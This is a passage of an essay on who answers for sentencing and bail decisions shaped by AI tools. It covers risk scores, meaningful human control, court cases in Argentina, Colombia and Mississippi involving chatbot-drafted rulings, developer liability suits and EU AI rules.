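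When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. A court system can address this by giving one office the job of checking norm groups, data entry and error rates. If nobody checks them, that office is to blame.

### Going back to the decision to rely

A common reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. Vallor and Vierkant attribute this reply to the philosophers Himmelreich and Johnson. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the particular error, but the people who adopted the system knew it was unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it.

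This reply fits the usual conditions for blame, which already cover people who cause their own ignorance. *Artificial intelligence in health care* states that a lack of control excuses a person only if she wasn't reckless, and a lack of understanding only if she wasn't negligent. A judge who didn't know that a tool was unreliable may therefore still be to blame if she should have found out.

In medical ethics, the decision to use a system at all is separate from the doctor's later decision whether to follow it for a particular patient. According to *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Technology-Assisted Care in Neurodegenerative Disease*, whether the first decision is reasonable depends on what people know about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Michigan's corrections department made that first decision for judges when it put COMPAS results into presentence reports. The department is to blame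 if it did so carelessly, and the judge is to blame if she gives a result more weight than the evidence supports.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) take a harsher view in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, concluding that doctors will be culpably ignorant of something whether or not they use an opaque system. They borrow the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act", which means an act by which someone culpably damages her own knowledge. A hospital that adopts an opaque system loses insight into the reasons for its diagnoses, while one that refuses it keeps human errors and biases that the system might have corrected.

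But it seems unfair to blame someone for ignorance she couldn't have avoided. If a judge compares the two options honestly and chooses the one likely to produce fewer errors, she has dealt with her ignorance as well as anyone could. So when we trace a wrong decision back to the choice to rely on the AI, we can blame anyone who was careless, but not a judge who relied on it carefully.

### Answering without being to blame

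The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that people can owe an explanation for harm that wasn't their fault. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, explains this view with two examples. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own should still apologise to the family and tell them what happened, because he had an obligation to guard against hitting people. On Kiener's view, someone who opens a door and breaks a vase standing behind it owes nobody an apology, because people have no obligation to guard against vases behind doors.

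A judge's office obliges her to guard against wrongful imprisonment, so she still has to explain a prison sentence even if it rested on an error she couldn't have found.

Kiener also thinks that people can take on responsibility after the event. Lang and colleagues make a similar proposal for hospitals, in which doctors and others would voluntarily accept some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. This is harder in a court, because a judge who regrets a sentence may no longer have the power to change it, and a company that accepts responsibility may expose itself to a lawsuit.

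Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, would ask people to take responsibility only under certain conditions, including that the harm is more than trivial, that it can still be put right, and that nothing else would achieve the same good. The case of a man still in prison because of a mistaken score clearly meets the first two. Whether it meets the third is debatable, since a court might be able to correct his sentence without anyone taking responsibility for the mistake.

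Vallor and Vierkant object that these proposals don't explain why it matters who takes the responsibility. They also think knowledge and control are a distraction, because humans often lack both even when no machine is involved. Psychological research suggests that people are often unaware of what influenced a decision and invent reasons when asked, although researchers dispute how reliable some of these findings are. People still hold each other responsible, and Vallor and Vierkant think this is justified if it makes them more responsible over time. For this to work, each side must be vulnerable to the other. Software has no feelings, and the people who build and run it rarely have to face those it harms.

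This describes part of what happens at sentencing. The judge has to look at the man she is sending to prison, while the people who chose the system's weights never meet him. But the judge and the defendant were unequal long before courts used software, because he depends on her for his liberty and generally can't sue her. An AI adviser adds more people whom he can't hold to account.

### Meaningful human control at sentencing

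Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a remedy called meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. It applies to the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions, and it has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
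- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design or use knows enough about what the system can and can't do. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible, and is able to live up to that role.

A simple check for tracking is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the sentence changes. Suppose a defendant has just won a place on a treatment programme. His risk score may stay the same, but Judge Avery has read the file and gives him probation. The arrangement meets the tracking condition because she responds to a reason the score doesn't reflect. Judge Brook, who reads only the score, would impose the same sentence whether or not the defendant had the place.

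Age is a harder example. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame, but COMPAS gives younger people higher risk scores. A judge may therefore intend to be lenient with a young man because of his age, then sentence him more harshly because of a score that is high for the same reason. She can avoid this if she knows how strongly age affects the score.

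Most judges would fail the tracing condition. A judge knows that she must answer for the sentence, but may not know how often the score is wrong or for which defendants. The company's analysts may know this, but defendants can't question them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see the same split in automated cars, where managers may have the technical ability to prevent accidents but not the motivation, while drivers may have the motivation but not the skill. The condition requires one person to understand both the system's errors and their own responsibility for the decision, so it isn't met when the analyst understands one and the judge the other.

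Training judges in a tool's error rates would help, even if they didn't understand its formula. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be to blame when it kills civilians, even if he can't explain how it works. Similarly, a judge who relies heavily on a tool, knowing that nobody has tested it on local defendants, is to blame for doing so.

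They also look beyond the person using the system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety operator sat at the wheel. The legal process focused on the operator, who could have braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber also deserves some blame for testing features on public roads before they were safe, as do the state authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. In sentencing, the equivalents would be the legislators who require scores and the agencies that buy the tools.

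The conditions don't establish how much knowledge is enough. Two people could accept them and still disagree about whether a judge with half a day's training meets them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their proposal as a sketch that needs further work.

### Gap or bad luck?

Suppose Judge Avery is deciding whether to release a woman before trial. The county has tested its risk score thoroughly, and about one in ten released defendants with the woman's score commits a new offence. Avery checks the score's inputs, reads the file, hears both lawyers and releases her. A week later the woman robs a shop.

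There is no responsibility gap here, because the woman is responsible for the robbery. The score wasn't wrong, since a one-in-ten risk means some of these defendants will offend. Avery was unlucky, like the careful driver in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, who has her car checked regularly and isn't to blame when a wheel comes off.

A mistaken detention is a better test. Suppose the software sometimes counts convictions twice if a defendant has lived in two states, and the county's study included too few such defendants to reveal the problem. Avery takes the same care as before, follows a high score and detains a woman who would have done no harm. She loses her job. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds that responsibility generally rests with the treating doctor unless the technology had a fault that the doctor couldn't have foreseen or discovered. By that standard, Avery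 is not to blame.

Several philosophers think such cases are not very troubling. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare them to a bridge that collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. They think society can accept such failures if engineers make them as rare as the technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic than Matthias and challenges the pessimists to justify their concern. Tigard, as Vallor and Vierkant report, points out that people already know how to assign responsibility when a dog bites someone, though the dog is unpredictable and can't be responsible itself.

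Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the bridge comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care for an AI system would be. If technical experts set that standard alone, they may conclude in good faith that nobody was at fault in cases where the public would say somebody was.

They are right about the standard, but if everyone in Avery's case met a fair one, nobody has escaped deserved blame. For Avery, the wrong decision is bad luck. The detained woman still has a claim to an explanation and to her release. If she loses her job because of the mistaken detention, she will often bear that loss alone, though others could share it, as taxpayers do when a vehicle is lost on Mars.

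Bad luck also becomes a weaker excuse each time the error recurs. The same software fault can affect every defendant in the county who has lived in two states, whereas one judge's bad habits affect only her own cases. Once there are enough of these cases to reveal the pattern, whoever is in charge of the tool is to blame for failing to look for it. Waiting for complaints about wrong predictions won't be enough, because nobody can observe what a detained woman would have done if the judge had released her. The county has to compare the software's inputs with the original court records.

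## What happens when unchecked AI text enters a ruling?

On 4 June 2025, a criminal judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The fourth page of the ruling contained the line: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". A chatbot had evidently written it, and the judge had copied it by mistake along with the text he wanted.

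Higher courts in Argentina, Colombia and the United States have each had to decide what to do with a ruling partly written by a language model. Their answers differed, and two courts in Chubut, Argentina, disagreed about the same ruling.

### The Esquel robbery

According to the appeal judgment, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A.* (2025), somebody broke a window of a flat in November 2023, climbed in and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The prosecution relied mainly on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer who had watched it said he recognised the defendant, and an expert compared the images with photographs of the man, his clothes and his grey Renault Clio.

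The defence objected to both pieces of evidence. Its lawyer had seen no record of how the police copied the footage, and the expert's report had a later date than the one in the notice to the defence. Point IV of the ruling rejected both objections. The pasted text therefore dealt with whether the main evidence against the man was valid.

The three appeal judges noticed the line when they turned to point IV to see how the trial judge had answered the objections. The defence had not complained about AI. On 15 October 2025 the appeal judges annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. At the new trial, the prosecution could not show footage it had left out of the first one, and any new sentence could not be longer than the old one.

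Judges in Chubut may use language models under conditions the province's highest court set that April, in the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). They must not delegate decisions to a tool, and they must check its output and protect personal data. Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion on appeal, thought the trial judge had broken several of these rules. He had signed a ruling with the chatbot's remark still in it, so at the very least he had not supervised the output properly. Point IV also contained people's names, which suggested that he had not anonymised what he typed into the chatbot.

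Her colleague Martín Zacchino set out two possibilities. The judge might have worked out the answer himself and asked the chatbot to tidy his prose, or he might have typed in the facts and let the chatbot find the legal solution. The directives allow only the first. Nobody could tell which had happened, because the judge had recorded neither the tool he used nor his instructions to it. The words "without citations" also implied that somebody had removed the sources a reader would need to check the argument.

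The third judge, Hernán Dal Verme, asked what the trial judge had told the chatbot. The defendant had earlier convictions for property crimes. If the trial judge had mentioned them, they might have influenced its answer on whether the evidence was valid, even though they were irrelevant to that question. Dal Verme also looked for signs that the trial judge had decided the question himself. At the end of the trial, the judge had announced in court that he accepted both pieces of evidence, but he gave no reasons. Dal Verme concluded that the reasons in point IV were of uncertain origin and could not support a conviction.

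Estefanía conceded that the court would never have discovered the use of AI without the leftover line. If a judge had used a chatbot in the same way but deleted that sentence, his ruling would have stood.

### Trace the process or read the reasons?

The prosecutors challenged the annulment, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under the provincial code, a court may annul a ruling only if an irregularity substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The highest court held that breaking the AI directives breaches official duty but does not by itself meet either condition. Being unable to reconstruct how a judge wrote his ruling doesn't meet them either.

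The highest court also disagreed about what an appeal court may examine. A judge's deliberation is secret in Chubut, and the highest court held that an appeal court reviews only the reasons he published. It treated AI tools like textbooks, precedents and academic discussion, as aids that a judge does not have to list. It thought that making him account for them would threaten his independence. It sent the case back to the appeal court for different judges to decide the defence's original objections.

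The first court asked whether anyone could trace the judge's reasoning, and the second asked whether the published reasons were sound. One advantage of the second test is that an appeal court can apply it to any ruling, whoever drafted it. Another is that a judge gains nothing by deleting the evidence. The test also resembles the approach of the Supreme Court of Canada, which presumed that a judge who copied most of his reasons had still done his job.

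The second test could also matter to the Esquel defendant. Point IV describes the footage as evidence the prosecution had "presented and reproduced", but Zacchino pointed out that the prosecution never played it at the trial. An appeal court can find that mistake by comparing the ruling with the trial record, without knowing anything about the chatbot. The new panel can consider it because the defence had complained that the footage was not shown.

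But if a ruling's reasons are adequate, this test can't detect that the judge played no part in them. If language models can write a persuasive opinion for almost any conclusion, as Re expects, good reasons become weaker evidence that a judge has thought about the case. The highest court insisted on real and critical human control before the ruling. Yet a defendant may not inquire into the deliberation, so on appeal he can't prove that this control was missing, only that the reasons are bad.

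Much of the disagreement is about who should lose when the record doesn't show how the judge used the chatbot. The appeal court decided against the state, and the highest court decided against the defendant. There is a good argument for the appeal court's choice in a criminal case, because only the judge knew this and he could have recorded it in a minute. Annulment was still a drastic remedy for a missing record. The appeal court could have asked the judge for the conversation first, but neither judgment mentions anyone doing so.

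### Colombia's disclosed questions

Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, consulted ChatGPT 3.5 while hearing an appeal over an autistic child's therapy fees. The first judge had refused to exempt the family from the fees. Padilla reversed that decision and printed his questions to ChatGPT and its answers at the end of his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court then selected the case for review because of the AI use, and in ruling T-323 of 2024 it let his decision stand.

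The court attached conditions to the use of such tools. Giammalva Bonfigli, who compares the Colombian and Argentine rulings, reports these:

- A human judge must assess the case and decide it. A decision made without this is invalid.
- ChatGPT's answers are not a source of law.
- Its answers cannot replace the legal analysis that the judge has to carry out.

The court also warned that such tools can invent rulings and statutes, and that ChatGPT had no access to up-to-date legal databases. A judge who heeds that warning has to check every authority the tool supplies.

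Giammalva Bonfigli calls the Colombian test one of timing, which focuses on whether the judge consulted the tool before or after deciding. The Esquel judge might well have passed it, because he announced his verdict in court before writing the reasons. But he gave no reasons on the disputed evidence at the time, so the announcement shows only that he had chosen a result.

Disclosure helped Padilla's ruling more than timing did, because it let any reader, including the Constitutional Court, compare ChatGPT's answers with Colombian law. But as Giammalva Bonfigli notes, the Colombian ruling protected a child's access to health care, while the Argentine one sent a man to prison. A court might review the Argentine ruling more strictly even if both judges had been equally open about using AI.

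### Two orders in Mississippi

In April 2025 Mississippi banned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in its public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and activists sued in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. On 20 July the federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that briefly stops a law being enforced.

Much of the order was made up. PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge Kicked Off* (2026), a column hostile to the judge, quotes the appeal court's account of it. The order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint. It cited declarations by four people who either did not exist or had never appeared in the case, and it attributed words to the Mississippi law that were not in it.

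The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July, gave the new version the old date, and removed the original from the public docket. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a 30 July post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noted that the replacement still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a supposed 1974 federal appeals court decision that does not appear to exist.

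Mississippi asked Wingate for an explanation and asked him to put the original order back on the docket, but he refused both requests. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on a rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes. In August he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues. It incorporated the corrected order by reference, including the non-existent case.

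Wingate gave his explanation in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him. In a letter to the head of the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Somebody had then posted an early draft before the usual checks. He called this "a lapse in human oversight".

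That could explain the first order, but not the second. Wingate issued the replacement because the first version was unreliable, so his chambers should have checked it as carefully as almost anything they produced that year. His letter doesn't mention the *Cousins* citation, which had been public for nearly three months. He also didn't say whether he had read the original draft himself.

### What the Fifth Circuit objected to

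On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. The court's legal objections were at least as important to the injunction as the AI issue that headlines concentrated on.

The plaintiffs wanted Wingate to block parts of the law before the state had enforced them against anyone. Under the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision, a judge can do this only after working out everything the law covers and finding that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Stieber (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* that Wingate had dismissed this framework as a "supposed" formality. He thought the plaintiffs had satisfied it by naming books and programmes that were "arguably on the chopping block". The Fifth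 Circuit found that this fell far short of the required comparison, and criticised him for citing only two cases to show a free speech violation.

The judges also disagreed with the plaintiffs about what the law forbids. In the court's view, teachers may still discuss civil rights, Martin Luther King and *Of Mice and Men*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, an Associated Press report. The National Law Review's *Legal Analysis So Poor That It Hardly Deserves the Label* (2026) quotes the court's complaint that Wingate accepted the plaintiffs' claims as true with "barely a glance" at the state's arguments.

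A judge can make all these mistakes without AI, and an appeal court can vacate an injunction because of them. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, suggested that the district court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law. This reads as a jibe rather than a finding, because Wingate had admitted to using AI only in the July order, and a weak legal argument doesn't prove that AI wrote it.

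AI mattered much more to the decision to change judges. Legaltech Monitor (2026) reports that at the hearing on 31 August, Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the false material in Wingate's order "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning". Wingate had maintained that it didn't. The Fifth Circuit replied that he had only removed the invented facts and had not explained why the order should stand without them. It took this as a sign that he would struggle to set aside his earlier views. Smith added that embarrassment might tempt Wingate to prove he had been right, and that sending the case back to him would lower public respect for the courts.

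This reasoning is persuasive whether or not Wingate relied on the false material. If he did, he should have reconsidered the result once it was removed. If he didn't, the reasons he first published were not the reasons for his decision. The court could see the problem by comparing the two orders, so it didn't need to examine his private deliberation. It had both only because the state had kept the original and supplied a copy. In Esquel there was only one version, and the judges had to guess what came before it.

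The *Cousins* citation shows the risk of relying on others to find mistakes. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) quotes a passage of the opinion that dates the mistake's discovery to the oral argument, thirteen months after the law professors had written about it. Anyone with a legal database could have checked the citation in a minute, but it still ended up in an injunction that governed a whole state's schools.

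The plaintiffs wrote none of the false text and did not oppose the state's request to correct it, but they now have to argue their case again before a new judge. They would probably have lost the injunction on legal grounds anyway. When the Associated Press reported the decision, they still had several weeks to ask for a rehearing. The blocked parts of the law were due to take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused a rehearing.

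### What happened to the judges

The Fifth Circuit reassigned the case to give the parties a judge who could start afresh. Reassignment is not a disciplinary penalty, and Wingate kept his office. He told the administrative office that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what it was.

Wingate was one of two federal judges who admitted to Grassley that their staff had used AI to prepare faulty orders in unrelated cases. According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*, both said the orders had skipped their chambers' normal review. By that explanation, the failure lies with the staff, who were closest to the mistake, much as Elish found that pilots and operators take the blame for faulty systems. But a judge has far more control over a clerk than a pilot has over an autopilot, because the judge hires the clerk,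 sets the clerk's instructions and decides what to sign. Wingate accepted some responsibility, writing that it was his job to ensure that the cases he cites are genuine.

The Esquel judges also sent the file to Chubut's highest court, which supervises the province's judges, so that it could investigate their colleague. Under the provincial code they cited, improper delegation is a serious offence. If a judge hands judicial functions to subordinate staff, the resulting acts are invalid and the judge's conduct counts as poor performance of his duties. A judge in Chubut therefore may not let a clerk decide for him either, whatever happens in practice.

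The disciplinary referral remained open after the March 2026 reversal, according to a note Giammalva Bonfigli added to his July 2026 article. The referral matters more now because the highest court has ruled that the AI directives bind judges as official duties but don't give defendants a way to have a conviction annulled. If nobody enforces the directives through discipline, judges can ignore them at little risk.

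Lawyers who file false AI text have often faced a quicker response. The Esquel judgment lists several Argentine examples from 2025:

- In General Roca, an appeal court gave the lawyers a severe warning and informed their professional association.
- In Rosario, a lawyer cited an invented precedent to the very judges who had supposedly written it. They took this as a sign of good faith, but held that he still had a duty to check.
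- In Morón, near Buenos Aires, a civil court threw out an appeal that relied on non-existent precedents.

Courts don't punish AI use in itself. In 2026, a criminal appeal court in Morón dealt with a lawyer who had pasted fragments of his conversation with an AI system into an appeal. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that the court found this was not an independent ground of nullity, and that the outcome depended on the quality of his arguments and whether anyone had been harmed. Chubut's highest court had applied a similar test to a judge five months earlier.

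An opposing lawyer looks for flaws in a filing as soon as it arrives, and the judge can act on them the same week, but a ruling gets that kind of reading only if somebody appeals. Estefanía searched for earlier cases and found only one involving a judge's own ruling, in which US federal judge Julien Neals had to replace a decision that included non-existent precedents. She found no earlier case of a judge using an AI assistant to develop the grounds of a decision, though she noted that there might be some.

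### Which rules could an outsider check?

Most court rules require the judge to make the decision and check what the tool produces. They differ in how much anyone outside the judge's office could verify.

| What the judge must do, or did | Where | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the case personally | Chubut, Colombia | Very little, unless the judge leaves a trace |
| Review AI output before using it | Chubut | Only mistakes that a review should have caught |
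| Read the underlying documents | England and Wales | Only mistakes that reading would have prevented |
| Keep personal data out of the tool | Chubut | Nothing, without the judge's instructions to the tool |
| Have a second clerk review each draft, and attach printouts of cited cases | Wingate's chambers | Whether the cases exist, but not whether the review took place |
| Publish the questions and answers | Padilla's ruling in Colombia | The published exchange, but not whether it is complete |

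A judge's most important duties are the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can look up a case, compare a quotation with a statute, or match the parties named in a ruling with those in the complaint. Each of these checks would have exposed errors in the Mississippi order, but none would reveal that a judge had adopted a fluent and accurate draft without thinking about it.

Wingate's new rules also address some of his errors better than others. Printing every cited case from Westlaw should prevent another error like *Cousins*. It would not catch invented plaintiffs and declarations, the more serious falsehoods in the July order, because a case-law database doesn't contain them. The second clerk would have to catch those by comparing the draft with the case file. Wingate's chambers already used a citation-checking tool, which itself contained AI, but did not run the July draft through it.

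International principles set a higher standard than these rules. Giammalva Bonfigli quotes one example, the European charter on AI in courts, which a Council of Europe body adopted in 2018. Under it, a judge should always be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result, and remain free to depart from it. She can go back to some of them with a research tool that links to real cases, but not with text from a chatbot that supplies no sources.

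The Ibero-American Commission for Judicial Ethics, which advises judges in Latin America, Spain and Portugal, recommends that courts avoid "black box" systems altogether. Taken literally, that would rule out ordinary chatbots, since nobody can follow how they turn a question into an answer. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, in Chubut, cited this advice in a judgment that also accepted that provincial rules allow ChatGPT. The two positions are compatible only if checking the output can make up for not understanding how the tool produced it, which is realistic for a citation but much less so for a summary of a long file.

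Estefanía believed that the principles of transparency and supervision already require a judge to state in the ruling what help he had from AI. The highest court held that a judge has no duty to document his tools. After that decision, a Chubut judge who discloses a conversation with a chatbot gives the losing side material for an appeal that it would not have if he kept quiet. Padilla's ruling came before the Constitutional Court because he had disclosed his use of AI.

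A duty to disclose would remove the honest judge's disadvantage only if someone could catch judges who didn't disclose. Courts could, for example, supply the AI tool themselves and keep its logs, so that an inspector could compare a sample of rulings with what the judges had asked and received. Keeping the logs confidential would partly address concerns about judicial independence. A judge could still use a private account, but he would then be breaking a rule deliberately and could no longer call it a lapse in oversight.

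## Who answers for what the advice said?

In Esquel and Mississippi, the judges' own offices produced the text that caused the trouble, but a risk score usually comes from outside the judge's office. Several people, most of whom will never meet the defendant, have made choices about the score before the judge opens the file.

### Who shapes a score before the judge sees it

Four groups of people can make a score wrong or misleading:

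- The developer chooses the factors and their weights. Its analysts know how well the formula predicted outcomes in their own data, but not whether a particular county keeps accurate records.
- Police officers, court clerks and probation staff enter the facts. They can compare an entry with the document or person it describes, but they may not know how much it will add to the score.
- A court administration or corrections department adopts the tool. It decides whether anyone tests it locally, what training judges get and how defendants can correct a record. It can also look at thousands of cases together, which a single judge can't.
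- Legislators, senior judges or county officials decide what should follow from a score, including which scores count as high risk.

Deciding where high risk begins takes a value judgment as well as statistics. Suppose that 30 of every 100 released defendants with a certain score commit a new offence before trial. Detaining all 100 would prevent those offences, but it would also jail 70 people who would not have offended. One official might accept that trade-off and another reject it without either making a mathematical mistake. Whoever sets the threshold is responsible for the trade-off, so it should be someone with the legal authority to decide who goes to jail, which a developer doesn't have.

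COMPAS comes with its low, medium and high risk bands already set. An agency that buys it and keeps those bands is responsible for that choice, even if nobody there discussed it. The judge is not to blame for where the bands are set, but she can depart from the rating, so she is to blame if she treats "high" as settling the matter.

### Why the judge rarely pays

In the United States, a judge's immunity from lawsuits is nearly absolute. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl had no lawyer. She thought the surgeons were removing her appendix. When she learned the truth years later and sued, the US Supreme Court held in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that the judge was immune. A judge keeps this protection even if she acted carelessly or maliciously, and loses it only for acts that are not judicial or when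 she clearly had no jurisdiction at all.

The usual justification for judicial immunity is that almost every case has a loser. If losers could sue the judge, the judge would have a reason to favour whichever party was more likely to sue. Immunity protects independent judging, but it leaves the person whom a judge has wronged to bear the harm. American courts often extend the same immunity to probation officers who prepare presentence reports, so an officer who copied a wrong fact into a report may be immune.

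The main remedy is an appeal, which can shorten a sentence or free a detained defendant but can't restore time already spent in custody or compensate for a lost job. Many pretrial detentions also end before an appeal court could rule on them.

Sometimes the state pays instead. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to compensation if their detention breached its right to liberty. However, a judge's good-faith reliance on a mistaken fact doesn't automatically make a detention order a breach. German law generally compensates people who were detained before trial and later acquitted, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. In the United States, the federal government and most states have schemes to compensate people who served time for crimes they did not commit. These schemes usually require a conviction, so they usually don't help someone detained only before trial.

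Compensation schemes that require innocence are poorly suited to people jailed because of mistaken risk scores. A woman may be guilty of theft and still have been safe to release until her trial. If a mistaken score kept her in jail for two months, her conviction would usually rule out compensation, although the two months might count towards her sentence.

### Rodgers v. Christie: suing the developer

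An injured person who can't sue the judge might sue whoever built the tool. June Rodgers tried this in New Jersey, where judges must consider the PSA before deciding on pretrial release.

In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, the US District Court for the District of New Jersey set out a mother's allegations. State police arrested Jules Black on 5 April 2017 for having a firearm despite a felony record. He had a low score on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and a court released him the next day without requiring bail money. Three days later he allegedly murdered her son Christian, who was 26.

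Rodgers sued the foundation that developed the PSA under the state's product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out firearm possession and sex crimes. The court dismissed the case in June 2019, holding that the PSA was information and guidance, not a product, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected it.

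In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit appeals court agreed, for two reasons. The foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially, and a formula is neither a physical object nor anything like one. The ruling is narrow. Rodgers hadn't contested the first reason, and it would not protect a company that sells its tool, as the maker of COMPAS does. The judges were also predicting how New Jersey's courts would read a state law, and their opinion is not binding precedent. Rodgers accepted that her other claims depended on the product claim, so neither court decided whether a developer could be liable for ordinary carelessness.

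The free speech argument has some merit. A criminologist who publishes a bad book about bail isn't liable for the crimes of people whom judges release after reading it. But the argument is weaker for the score, because New Jersey's judges have to consider it, while they are free to ignore a book.

The US District Court for the District of New Jersey gave a further ground that could matter more in future cases. Because a judge is free to reject the recommendation, the court said, the judge's discretion creates an obstacle "in every case" to proving that the score caused the harm. The Third Circuit did not rule on this. If other courts adopted this reasoning, the developer could blame the judge, who would be immune. Each rule is defensible on its own, but together they can leave the injured person with nobody to sue over a bad score. The foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures, welcomed the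 outcome in *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), which quoted the judge's statement that the PSA "merely informs" the decision.

Rodgers's case would have been hard to win under any rule. Some people with low scores will offend, so a single murder doesn't show that the formula was defective. She would have needed evidence that a better formula would have scored Black as dangerous and that the judge would then have detained him.

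### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act (European Union, 2024), the EU's general law on AI, places duties on developers before anyone suffers harm. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case.

An AI system can remain in the high-risk category even when a judge has the final say. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, so a developer can't make its product low-risk by requiring a human to review the output. In New Jersey, by contrast, the judge's final say helped the developer.

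An exemption covers systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. A tool that converts scanned filings into searchable text would probably qualify, but one that summarises the evidence is less likely to. Under the draft guidelines, a preparatory function loses the exemption if its output materially influences how someone examines an individual case, and a judge who reads the summary instead of the file depends on it heavily. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour or reliability, so it excludes tools that score a person's risk of reoffending.

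Some of the tools that judges consult may still fall outside the category:

- The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output. A fixed points table like the PSA's may not count as AI at all.
- Classification depends on the purpose that the provider states. A general chatbot that a judge opens on her own initiative may have no stated judicial purpose. A court that adapts one for its judges could become the provider itself and take on a provider's duties.
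- Tools for lawyers are outside the justice category, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes, because lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. A judge may still read the results in their filings.

The guidelines are a draft and don't bind anyone, so courts may eventually read the Act differently.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists the main duties for high-risk systems as risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. The EU AI Act divides these duties between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, which here would be the court or its administration. The provider must test and document the system and explain its accuracy and limits to the deployer. A judge needs this information to rely on a score responsibly. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign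 oversight to people with enough training and authority.

Two of the people who shape a score fit this scheme badly. Officials who only decide that a score of 5 means detention are neither providers nor deployers. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, but this general requirement doesn't clearly cover a single false conviction in one woman's file.

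None of these duties applies to court systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the duties will now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states. It also softens a duty that matters for judges' training. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

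Systems already in use have longer to comply. datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for those intended for public authorities. A court could therefore lawfully use an older high-risk tool for almost four more years before these duties apply to it, provided nobody significantly changes its design.

Even then, the Act gives an injured person no right to damages. Authorities can fine a provider that breaks the rules, but anyone seeking compensation has to rely on some other law.

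### Does lost liberty count as damage?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is the obvious candidate for holding an AI developer liable. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, software is a product and an AI developer is a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

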